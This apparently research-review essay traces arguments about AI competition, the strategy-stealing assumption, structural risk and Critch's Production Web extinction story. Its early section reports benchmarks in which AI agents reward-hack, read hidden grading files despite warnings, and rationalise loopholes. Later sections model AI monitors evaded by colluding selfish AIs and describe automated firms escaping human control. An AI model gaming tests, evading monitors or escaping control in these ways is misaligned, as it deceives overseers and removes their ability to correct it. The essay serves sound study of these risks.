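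The two kinds of selection can also merge. *What failure looks like* says the search might happen across a whole economy, with engineers adjusting automated companies until they perform well. Suppose two such companies are expanding as fast as they can, one because its owner wants growth and the other against its owner's wishes. An outsider might see no difference between them. Better alignment would stop only the second, and the first would still put pressure on slower-growing rivals. The strategy-stealing assumption concerns whether those rivals could keep up by copying its methods. Later experiments that trained language models to win over audiences brought market competition and training even closer together.

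### Proxy-seeking in current models

Christiano said in the 2023 talk that if these problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably come before any disaster. Researchers now have plenty of evidence of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success. The experiments mostly test behavior within a single task, so they provide much more evidence about the pursuit of measurable stand-ins than about any long-term search for influence.

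In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven AI agents to build models that predict numbers or labels from tables of data. In one of the three tasks, many rows came from the same source, such as a device or a user. An agent could learn the real pattern in the data or look up the average result for each source. The lookup raised the score on a public test that contained the same sources, but did not help on a hidden test with new sources. Across all tasks, 57.1 percent of runs involved reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5, which often logged no experiments, to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

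In half the runs, the agent's only instruction was to improve the public score, so an agent that used the lookup was arguably doing what it was told. The other half are a better test of intent alignment because their instructions warned against this sort of shortcut. With the warning, the average cheating rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4 improved most, from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated slightly more often. In runs that both AI judges classed as hacking, six of the seven agents showed at least 88 percent of the time that they recognized the problem, so ignorance doesn't explain the result.

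A second experiment did not need judges. For 89 programming tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) left the solution and the grading tests in a folder where the agent could find them. Software recorded any access to those files. They tested five models, most newer than those in BaitBench, with instructions that ranged from no warning to an explicit order not to read the folder. The table gives the results for two of the models.

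| Warning | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any unintended way of solving the task | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Don't read the folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic, since developers can't forbid a loophole they haven't discovered. Much like GPT-5.6 Sol, the other three models cheated less as the warnings became more specific.

Intent can also be hard to judge from the models' behavior. Claude Opus 5, which had not been warned against it, read the grading file on one task, told the user, and offered to redo the work without it. That looks more like a misunderstanding of the rules than a betrayal. GLM-5.2 had been told not to read the folder's contents. After running the programs inside it, the model reasoned that running them might not count as reading.

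How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test, so these percentages don't measure a general tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues gave four of the same models two other tests of reward hacking. On one, which agents could pass only by cheating, the models cheated 78 to 100 percent of the time, and on the other they cheated in at most 2 percent of cases. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty programming tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer showed the reward hacking users had reported in earlier ones. Developers can evidently train away particular tricks, but Claude's results on BaitBench suggest that other tricks can remain.

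Models seem to cheat more on harder tasks. In *Coding or Cheating?*, more of the models tended to cheat as tasks got harder, and Roth and colleagues also found that cheating increased with difficulty. In BaitBench, the rate fell from 70.7 percent with 100 rows of data to 47.9 percent with 100,000, probably because more data made the honest pattern easier to learn. If this holds generally, models will be most likely to cheat on work at the limit of their abilities, which people often find hard to check.

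Limited evidence suggests that training itself also makes models more likely to exploit loopholes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates from different tests, but cites one comparison within a single family of models. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 percent of cases, while a version with further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, did so in 13.9 percent.

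## 2019 to 2025: can aligned AI copy whatever strategy wins?

Suppose developers learn to prevent reward hacking and hidden aims, and people whose AI systems do what they want control 99 percent of the world's resources. An AI with a different goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, controls the other 1 percent. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano asked whether these people could expect to keep their 99 percent. He thought it plausible, because people with aligned AI could copy any strategy the other AI used to gain influence.

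The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to do with it, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. If the assumption holds, intent alignment protects people even in a fiercely competitive world. Their AI only has to match its rivals at gathering resources, which people can later use for what they care about.

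### An argument from board games

The name comes from game theory. In the 1940s the mathematician John Nash showed that the second player in the board game Hex has no winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow the second player's strategy. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible. Hex can't end in a draw, so the first player must have a winning strategy, but the proof doesn't show what it is.

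Jessica Taylor (2017), in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, applied similar reasoning to groups competing for shares of a fixed total. Her games are symmetric, so players who swap moves also swap shares. Suppose 99 of 100 players form a coalition against the last one. Each of the 99 can choose moves at random with the same probabilities as the outsider. By symmetry, each player then expects 1% of the total, so the coalition expects 99%. In general, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total.

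Minorities have no such guarantee. In one of Taylor's games, each player picks a number, and those who chose the most popular one split the prize. A majority can secretly agree on a random number and win nearly all of the prize.

The theorem also assumes that the coalition knows how its opponent chooses moves and can make the same ones. Taylor warned that this is harder in the real world, where the best way to gain resources depends on who and where you are. Christiano thought a strategy was easiest to copy when the goal was money, since an aligned AI could run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. Copying would be harder in a parliament whose obscure rules happened to favor one set of values.

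He imagined the aligned AI searching for plans by the same methods as its rival, and so finding equally good ones without having to watch and imitate it. This answers a reader who compared strategy stealing to a gunfighter who decides to copy his opponent only after seeing him draw. The same reader's point about surprise was stronger. A hidden group with a quarter of 1 percent of the world's resources might be able to kill almost everyone else in a single attack, and the majority could have struck first only if it had known the group existed. Strategy stealing therefore works only if a small secret attacker can't destroy a much larger defender, and aligning the majority's AI doesn't guarantee that.

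### Christiano's exceptions

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and considered the failure of alignment the most important. If every smart AI inevitably wanted paperclips, building one would greatly help people who wanted paperclips but no one else. A partial failure, in which AI worked better for goals that are easy to check, would also give people with those goals an advantage over everyone else. *What failure looks like* describes a similar pattern, in which police forces get better at reducing complaints than at preventing crime.

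Companies and governments might have the same bias, if large groups of people work together best when they pursue something measurable. Christiano worried about this less because he thought institutions were still considerably weaker than humans in the relevant sense. Simple goals might also be easier for allies to agree on.

Values also change between generations. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for our century could do little to bring them about. Christiano called this the most obvious way strategy stealing has failed in the past, but he was inclined to accept it, since his own values exist only because earlier generations were replaced by later ones. He also saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, after which people could choose whether to hand over to successors with different values.

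Threats were another exception. If 99 percent of agents want one thing and 1 percent want another, the minority can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority can't copy that strategy. Christiano had no strong view about how serious the problem was.

Christiano ended up thinking the strategy-stealing assumption was mostly true. One reviewer praised his list of ways it could fail, but concluded from it that the assumption was mostly false. They may have disagreed less than it seems, because Christiano offered the assumption as a default to test against possible failures, and said that enough failures might be a reason to drop it.

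### Wei Dai's objections

Dai thought an AI that stayed under its user's control would struggle to match one that didn't. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may know that your opponent is taking better positions, but you can do nothing about it unless you let your own program choose all your moves. Christiano had earlier described safe AI systems that served narrow, short-term wishes, such as arranging a meeting or fixing a bug. Dai asked how such a system could compete with one making superhuman plans for the next thousand years.

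Christiano answered that the narrow designs were steps in training. Owners of the finished system would ask it to gather influence they could use later and to make sure they stayed in control. It would be as good as any unaligned AI at judging which resources were worth having. That would meet Dai's objection, but the alignment would have to be very good, because people would be trusting a machine to accumulate power in ways they couldn't follow and then to let them use it.

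In the same discussion, Dai suggested that an unaligned AI might choose a strategy that involved creating vast numbers of suffering minds, because decent rivals would refuse to copy it. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

Dai later used a game to argue against the idea that rivals are dividing a fixed total. Two equally strong powers, A and B, each value winning at 3 and a ruined world at 0. B values A's victory at 0, but A values B's victory at 2. A moves first, and each side can press a button, pass or surrender. A side that presses has a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of ruining the world. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

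If B gets a turn, it will press, because 0.6 × 3 is 1.8 and passing is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this:

| A's choice | What happens | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A wins 60% of the time; otherwise ruin | 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses and wins 60% of the time; otherwise ruin | 1.2 |
| Surrender | B wins for certain | 2.0 |

So A surrenders and B gets everything without pressing the button, even though A made no mistake and B has no better weapons. A can't copy B's strategy without giving up the values it is competing for. If A had cared as little about B's victory as B did about A's, it would have pressed the button and won 60 percent of the time.

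The researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that once alignment is almost completely solved, people who care mainly about long-run resources are dividing a nearly fixed total. He allowed a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a small region of space collapses into a more stable state and the collapse spreads, destroying everything it reaches. Dai suggested two more, war and the race for space. In his model of the race, two rivals each own half of one galaxy, and each burns half of its resources to compete for a second. Greenblatt expected far less waste, because a tiny fraction of a civilization's resources might be enough to launch an enormous number of probes at nearly the highest useful speed. They disagreed about how much more territory a civilization could gain by using more energy, and Greenblatt said he hadn't studied the question seriously.

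### What stays expensive after alignment

In his July 2025 talk "Can goodness compete?", Joe Carlsmith said he expected machines to eventually outcompete human labor in almost every job. This doesn't settle whether human values would lose too. For example, when a parent hires a guard to protect her children, the guard supplies the labor and her values direct it. A machine can replace the guard without the parent caring any less or the children being any less safe.

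In the most hopeful version of this picture, everyone has an AI that earns money and fights wars for them, then brings back resources for them to spend on a good life. Carlsmith found this vision strange in many ways, but it let him set aside the weakness of human workers and ask whether people with good values would be at a disadvantage even with the best machines working for them.

The alignment tax is the extra cost or delay of building and running an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one. In a shorter version of the talk, Carlsmith distinguished this tax from one that the AI's values themselves impose, according to Schaeffer's notes (2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). Even if technical alignment research eliminated the first tax, so that engineers could give an AI any values at no extra cost, an AI that refuses to lie would still lose some deals to one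 that lies.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* includes a simple model of this second tax. AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. One variant gives humans a share *x* of its resources and another gives them nothing. Monitors catch the selfish variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources. The selfish variant spreads if *σq* is less than *x*. Suppose the generous variant gives away 10 percent, and monitors catch the selfish one half the time and take 30 percent of its resources. The expected penalty is then 15 percent, which exceeds the 10 percent given away, so the generous variant survives.

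The result can change if the monitors are AIs from the same population and the selfish ones never report anyone. With these figures, once more than a third of the population is selfish, the penalty falls below 10 percent and the generous variant dies out. Christiano's strategy avoids the disadvantage of generosity by giving nothing away until the competition is over, but that harms people who need food in the meantime.

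### When good values would be a handicap

Carlsmith was most worried about locust-like values. Someone who wants paperclips will conquer a galaxy to use it, whereas a Locust might burn all of it to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Locusts can defeat everyone else only if burning extra fuel keeps adding a useful amount of speed, far more than in Shulman's 2012 estimate, or if attackers can take settled galaxies from people who have used part of their wealth to live well.

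One commenter on the talk put the chance that defense beats attack in space at about 80 percent, and so guessed that leaving Locusts completely unrestrained would lose only about 20 percent of the future's value. Like Hanson, the commenter thought the first settlers could hold a place with few resources. But the most efficient structures might be too large to dodge incoming weapons, and a weapon that set off vacuum decay or made stars explode would favor attackers. Carlsmith was surprised by how confident people were about space warfare, which has never happened.

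Moral limits on how an AI pursues its goals would put it at a disadvantage if lying, stealing and breaking promises helped it even after victims and allies responded. That seems more likely in a single decisive struggle than in a long series of trades. If agents could inspect one another's motives, as Bostrom suggested, an AI that could prove it would never cheat might attract better partners than one that couldn't.

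A related danger is that the most productive or powerful way to organize a society might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. If miserable workers produced more than contented ones, decent societies would have to match the cruelty or fall behind. Liberal democracies have done well over the past century, but Carlsmith thought a hundred years was a very small sample of possible political systems. According to Schaeffer, another talk at the workshop argued that even harmless-looking technologies can reduce well-being by helping the institutions that limit it outcompete others. Schaeffer couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong.

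Biological humans are fragile, so an AI that needs to protect them has a weakness that a paperclip-maker lacks. Christiano had pointed out that an unaligned AI could threaten to release a plague. The threat works only if protecting people takes far more resources than endangering them, and if the attacker has nothing equally vulnerable. Machines need power stations and chip factories, so the aligned AI might have the advantage instead. Christiano thought people could go into cold storage as a last resort and be revived later, though most would hate a world where that was necessary.

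Agents that don't care what their successors want can save the effort of checking them. They save little if the successors are exact copies. But if minds keep changing as they learn, as Bostrom expected, a civilization that insisted on understanding each new generation before trusting it would grow more slowly than one that didn't.

Some values may also be easier to spread by argument. Christiano imagined that it might be easier to convert people to a simple creed, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to subtler aims. This matters if people in power remain open to persuasion and the most persuasive ideas aren't the best ones. People could protect themselves by tightly controlling how they talk to outsiders, but they would give up much of the conversation that might improve their values.

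Finally, agents that reflect less can act sooner. Such an agent might choose a strategy that involves a lot of suffering without considering that suffering, even though it would be horrified if it did. Acting sooner is an advantage if early movers can win something permanent, like unclaimed galaxies, before their mistakes ruin them. Christiano had made a similar point about agents willing to gamble with the world's survival. Taking a long time to think carefully about what to do with the universe would be dangerous if others were launching probes in the meantime.

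An audience member pointed out that bad agents may have scruples and weaknesses too. Carlsmith agreed that he was cheating a little, because he could choose whichever rival would give good values the most trouble. Strategy stealing would have to be an extraordinary principle to hold against every possible set of values. The practical question is which values competition will produce, and Locusts may never appear. But Carlsmith thought there would be pressure toward values like theirs. Someone who has come to love money for its own sake keeps earning after someone who wants money to help people has stopped to help them.

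### Why Locusts won't sign a treaty

Like Alexander's fish farmers, two paperclip-makers burning galaxies to beat each other would both benefit from an enforceable agreement to slow down. Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about such negative-sum competition because better technology might make promises easier to enforce.

Locusts want to burn galaxies, so they lose nothing by doing it. Similarly, an agent that loves weapons for their own sake would see no reason to disarm in an arms race. Carlsmith compared cooperating with Locusts to cooperating with a leopard, since being nice to a leopard doesn't make it nice in return. Good agents, like the artists on Alexander's island, would have to buy Locusts off or overpower them. Carlsmith therefore thought the best futures would probably require preventing Locusts from arising or growing powerful, though the controls this might take frightened him.

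Carlsmith also asked whether a world of Locusts would be as empty as people suppose. They would have to build spaceships and outthink intelligent opponents, so they would probably keep learning and inventing. One listener doubted this, since a mindless blight might spread well. Carlsmith replied that a blight would eventually meet problems it couldn't solve or smarter enemies.

Locusts would be conscious, unlike Bostrom's uninhabited society, if any mind able to model itself and the world is conscious, which Carlsmith thought was an open question. He was more doubtful about pleasure, which might not come with getting what one wants. Beauty might survive if it is closely tied to function, but he didn't find missiles, for example, especially beautiful. Locusts might cooperate because it was useful, but that would give them little reason to be kind to the weak. If their world stayed full of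 competing strategies, it might be as varied as an ecosystem.

But like art among Bostrom's uploads, these things would last only as long as they helped agents compete. Carlsmith suggested that people might feel about a world of Locusts roughly as they feel about nature today, which some love and others see as full of suffering. He thought unrestrained competition was too likely to be terrible for anyone to let it run.

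## 2018 to 2026: structural risk becomes a field of research

Restraining competition mostly takes laws, treaties and other institutions, since an engineer who improves one AI system does nothing to restrain its rivals. In 2018 few people were studying how institutions could restrain competition in AI. One was Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford. He and his colleagues argued that AI could cause great harm even if nobody misused it and every system worked as its makers intended.

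### Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, for example to fake a video of a politician. In an accident, an AI system does something nobody intended, such as driving into someone. Either way, somebody could have prevented the harm by being better motivated or more careful.

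Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the First World War to illustrate structural risk, which comes from the incentives and environment around a technology and needs no faulty system or malicious user. According to one prominent account, European armies depended on railways with interlocking timetables, so a country had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Governments that mostly wanted to defend themselves had little time to find out whether their neighbors wanted the same. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but a technology can clearly create danger by changing the choices people face. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

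AI can make a war more likely even if the war itself involves no AI systems. Nuclear deterrence works only if each country could still strike back after a surprise attack. If AI became good enough at finding hidden submarines and missiles, a country might fear losing its weapons and fire first in a crisis.

Structural pressures can also affect how people build AI. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car compare badly with competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. One engineer could have prevented this crash by leaving the brake on, but the pressure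 would have remained, and somebody might have given in to it later.

Structural risk is therefore much broader than selection-driven value loss. For example, a nuclear war can start out of mutual fear without one set of values outcompeting another. Structure can also contribute to proxy-optimizing misalignment. The care-home owner in the first town might know that she would learn more from inspections than from a satisfaction score, but be unable to pay for them while her rivals keep cutting prices.

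### Value erosion

*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda for the new field, listed four ways advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. A government could use surveillance and autonomous weapons to make its rule almost impossible to overthrow. Great powers could go to war. Superhuman AI could have goals that don't match human values. Even if people avoided all three, they could suffer "value erosion from competition", in which everyone repeatedly has to choose between pursuing what they ultimately value and adapting to competition to gain wealth and power.

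So on Dafoe's account, solving alignment would still leave value erosion. He thought that building the right institutions was plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with all four dangers, and that without them it might take "a technical miracle". Calling institutions close to sufficient seems too strong, because no institution can make companies use an alignment method that nobody has invented. The claim is more plausible if the institutions could also stop companies from building dangerous systems until such a method exists.

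The agenda does account for the difficulty of the technical problem. It classes safety as easy if it costs perhaps 1 to 10 percent as much as developing the system, medium at 10 to 100 percent, and hard or nearly impossible above that. These are rough categories for an alignment tax. If the tax is small and being slightly ahead brings little extra profit or power, competitors can probably afford to pay it. If the tax is large and the leader wins almost everything, they will be tempted not to. Cheaper ways to make AI safe would lower the tax, but they would not remove a care home's cost of paying someone to talk to its residents.

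Dafoe (2020) argues in *AI Governance* that intense competition can push people to sacrifice any value that reduces their performance, just as it can push them to cut corners on safety. He suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopolies. His later handbook chapter adds an example from Mark Zuckerberg's notes for an appearance before Congress. Zuckerberg planned to answer any proposal to break up Facebook by saying that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

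In the 2018 definition, the actors keep their values but, like Alexander's fish farmers, can't act on them without losing out to competitors. The 2020 essay adds that countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values can spread through competition, much as the scroungers did among Alexander's rats.

A common objection is that centuries of technological progress and fierce competition have left people freer and richer. In the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) replies that life didn't obviously improve after people adopted farming. The later gains may have come because industry and governments needed educated, cooperative people, and AI could remove that need.

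Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes the spread of farming in more detail. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer, though most people would probably not have chosen this. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" when competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

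Assadi concedes that many practices survive today despite seeming uncompetitive. For example, many countries regulate nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. One explanation is that technology now changes so fast that the most competitive way to run a country changes before selection can spread it everywhere. If so, the danger might be greatest after technological progress slows and the same practices stay advantageous for a very long time.

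### How much would two rivals risk?

Dafoe's handbook chapter also uses game theory to estimate how dangerous a race for advanced AI could get. In the game, two leaders keep raising the risk of war until one backs down. They face the same risk because a war would hurt both.

Suppose each leader privately values winning at somewhere between 0 and 100, with every number equally likely. If both play as well as they can, each can expect to give up about 17, a third of the average value of 50. If winning the race would be as much better than the present as nuclear war would be worse, Dafoe reasons, a leader should be willing to accept up to a 33 percent chance of nuclear war.

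That assumes both leaders are rational, understand the game and can see what risks the other is taking. Dafoe expects real races to be worse. Auctioning $10 can raise far more than $10 if every bidder has to pay, because people who have already bid keep bidding to avoid losing their money. Leaders might do the same, especially if they care about honor or staying in office. Each leader might also believe that their own AI is safe and their rival's is reckless, and respond by taking more risks. All of this could happen even if every AI system did what it was told.

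### Many people and many machines

Meanwhile, some computer scientists were asking whether technical research could do more about such problems. In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote ARCHES, a research agenda that examines 29 research areas for their value in preventing human extinction. It sorts problems into four cases, by whether one or several human parties give instructions and whether one or several AI systems carry them out.

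| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human party** | An owner instructs the manager of her only home | The owner of a chain instructs many managers who share staff |
| **Several human parties** | Residents, families and the council want different things from the same manager | Every home in town has its own owner and its own manager |

Intent alignment mainly concerns the top left cell. Solving it there would help in the other cells, since a manager that ignores its own owner is unlikely to serve a divided family any better. But it wouldn't settle whose wishes a shared manager should follow, or stop the homes in the bottom right cell from pushing one another to cut care.

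ARCHES also separates disasters from the social conditions that make them more likely. These conditions include unsafe races to develop AI, machines displacing people from the economy, and people losing skills because they rely on machines. For example, a company could release a misaligned system by mistake because it was racing its competitors and didn't check for misalignment.

Later that year Critch scored ten areas of research by how much they would help prevent extinction. He gave 8 out of 10 to accountability, or holding the makers of AI systems responsible for what they do, and 7 to the study of how to combine many people's preferences. He gave only 1 to teaching machines what a user prefers, although it is central to making AI do what its principal wants. Critch expected companies to work on this anyway because it helps them sell products. He also gave 8 to interpretability, the study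 of how an AI system reaches its decisions, so he didn't simply prefer research on groups.

These scores were one researcher's judgment. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* acknowledges that the post containing them gave no concrete story of how people would die out. Critch supplied one in 2021 with the "production web" of automated companies.

Other researchers disagreed widely about which scenario to worry about. In a survey published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett contacted 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 responded. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The options were a single superintelligence taking over, many systems seeking influence, a society optimizing for the wrong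 measures, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and anything else.

Respondents disagreed widely, no scenario dominated, and most had little confidence in their own estimates. Selection-driven value loss wasn't one of the named options, so anyone who feared it most would have had to choose "anything else". We therefore can't tell from the survey how seriously researchers took it.

### Where the idea came from

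Hanson, Bostrom and Alexander had all described harm that nobody intends, but the idea of structural risk mostly came from elsewhere. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention none of the three in their 2019 article. They take their main examples from the study of war and deterrence and ask more social scientists and historians to get involved. Zwetsloot was then finishing a doctorate in political science. Dafoe, according to 80,000 Hours, had previously studied conflict between great powers and whether technology determines the course of history.

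The field also drew on accident theory. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complex, and their parts so closely linked, that accidents are to be expected. Dafoe's 2018 agenda cites him when discussing the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off US markets. Automatic safeguards stopped the crash before people could step in.

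The idea of value erosion draws more on the upload literature. In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe thanks Daniel Dewey for its statement of the idea and cites Hanson only on whether AI progress will be sudden. But he recommends the chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that reworks Bostrom's 2004 paper. In the 2020 essay, which adds the spread of bad values, Dafoe credits the 2004 paper directly, along with Hanson's *The Age of Em* and Christiano's phrase "greedy patterns". He says in a footnote that Hanson tends not to emphasize the loss of value in his own scenario.

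Citations may understate Bostrom's influence. Dafoe's center was part of the institute that Bostrom directed, the two had written a paper together, and the agenda's acknowledgments include both Bostrom and Shulman. Still, it seems that political scientists supplied the general idea of structural risk, and that Bostrom and Hanson helped supply its most extreme long-run case.

Alexander's influence appears a little later, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which places his "ascended economy" alongside the work of Perrow and of Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Assadi credits Alexander, Bostrom, Dafoe, and Critch and Krueger, but singles out Hanson.

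### What researchers study now

By 2025, the effect of competition on safety had become a standard topic in surveys of AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats races as a factor that can worsen almost any other danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a market failure in which companies don't bear the full cost of the harm their products do. If someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without their consent, for example, the victim suffers much of the harm. A company that spends heavily on preventing this may fall behind one that doesn't. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds little evidence about how well these work over time.

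In a formal model of firms racing to build human-level AI, adding firms can make the race riskier. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that the model assumes being first is enormously valuable and that there is some chance of catastrophe. Firms would have less reason to hurry if being second were nearly as good.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgments of 272 experts. One considered competition a major factor in cases where chatbots had assisted suicides, because companies want to keep users engaged and may have their chatbots say whatever users want to hear. Another raised their estimates of harm after reading colleagues' comments about companies cutting corners. These are individual opinions, but the first describes a plausible way for the two kinds of loss to combine, in which competition rewards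 engagement and a chatbot that pursues this proxy may stop serving its user.

Most of this work concerns safety, which is only one of the things competition might erode. It deals less with leisure, art and conscious experience, which were Bostrom's main concerns. *Gradual Disempowerment* is closer to the older arguments, because it considers how a whole society could lose control without any AI system rebelling.

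### Is the category too broad?

Nearly every large danger involves people failing to cooperate, so calling a risk structural may not help anyone address it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, defines structural risk fairly strictly. The harm must come from interactions among people, organizations or AI systems, and changing just one person's behavior, or one system's alignment or safety controls, could not have prevented it. The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment because structural risks are a much bigger category and often each need their own approach. Google DeepMind expects much of the plan's technical work to help with structural risks as well.

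By that definition, the Uber crash wasn't structural, even though Zwetsloot and Dafoe used it to show why structure matters. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says the category could include only risks where structural causes are especially important, but warns that this would make its boundaries vague. Most disasters probably involve a mixture of bad incentives, bad judgment and bad intentions.

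The word "structural" can also make it too easy to excuse people. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. Uber's engineers were under pressure, but they also made a bad decision, and a good investigation would include both facts.

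Dafoe answers the criticism that structural risk is too broad by describing structure as a lens to use alongside misuse and accidents. A distant cause can also be a better target than a close one. In his example, discouraging smoking can do more good against cancer than investing in chemotherapy. This works for smoking because researchers know how it causes cancer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that competition often acts through other mechanisms, and that anyone who blames it needs to establish its effects in the case at hand. Liability and customers' demand for reliable products can push companies to be more careful.

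Assadi deals with the same objection by narrowing the question. If every failure to cooperate counted, even an asteroid strike could be blamed on competition, because each country hopes another will pay for the defenses. Assadi therefore considers only futures in which people avoid extinction in the near term and competition continues. Three things might then let people choose their future: a world government, strong cooperation among several powers, or defenses strong enough for a society to ignore its rivals.

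This makes a rough forecast possible. Suppose someone gives a world government a 30 percent chance, strong cooperation a 40 percent chance if there is no world government, and strong defenses a 50 percent chance if there is neither. The chance of having none of the three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 percent. If competition would certainly decide the future in that case, 21 percent is the lowest probability that person can consistently give to an evolutionary future. The figures are invented, but they show what someone would have to believe to dismiss the danger. They also suggest what to work on. Assadi warns, however, that stopping competition may be impossible and that trying could create serious risks.

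## 2021: the dispute over whether intent alignment would be enough

In the spring of 2021, four researchers argued about whether people who can't stop competition could survive it with AI that does what its owners want. On March 31, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person, company or machine is the cause. In the comments, Christiano, Shulman and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied that extinction in these stories does have an ordinary cause, which is that the machines don't do what their owners want.

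### The Production Web

The main story begins when researchers publish a new way to combine language processing with planning. Competing software companies use it to build management assistants, which study a business's cash flow, messages and working relationships and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff and settle quarrels without them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry, and some companies use it to replace their chief executives.

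The most automated companies negotiate faster and close more deals, so they trade more and more with one another. Some supply materials, property, construction and utilities, and others use robots to build almost anything. Eventually these companies, together called the production web, can run without outside input. One of them adapts the management assistant software to do engineering, including upgrading itself. Within a few years most of the companies have no human workers left, and those who leave receive generous retirement packages.

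For a while people do very well, because goods are cheap and plentiful. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the records they would need to follow what is happening. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. Lawyers can't show that anyone has been harmed, because the main test in competition law is whether consumers benefit, and consumers are getting bargains.

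By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't get past their defenses. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

Each company is roughly trying to maximize production in its own industry, but its actual objective is a large, opaque set of numbers that developers tuned early on to get good business results.

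The story is much like Alexander's "ascended economy", and Critch told it several times with different actors. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries follow or fall behind, and eventually no government can shut down the production web without a civil war.

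A faster version takes a couple of years. Automated organizations trading in a new digital currency give people free houses and food, so hardly anyone objects to them. They then build self-replicating factories, each producing five more a day until its resources run out. With unlimited resources, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days.

### Why fixing one company may not help

Critch called this kind of competition a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead. Changing the whole group's mind may be an easier way to keep one walker away from the restaurant than persuading that person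 to leave the group.

In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch compared this pressure to a control loop, which maintains the same result despite disturbances. Competition keeps replacing slow producers with fast ones whether machines take over management or engineering first.

Suppose regulators found that a company's software was neglecting people, and repaired it. If the repair slowed the company down, its rivals would take its business, as the cheaper care homes did in the second town, and the rest of the web would continue without it.

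Critch thought it valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give individual AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He admitted that nobody had worked out what level would be tolerable. He also thought some processes of this kind were good, such as a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

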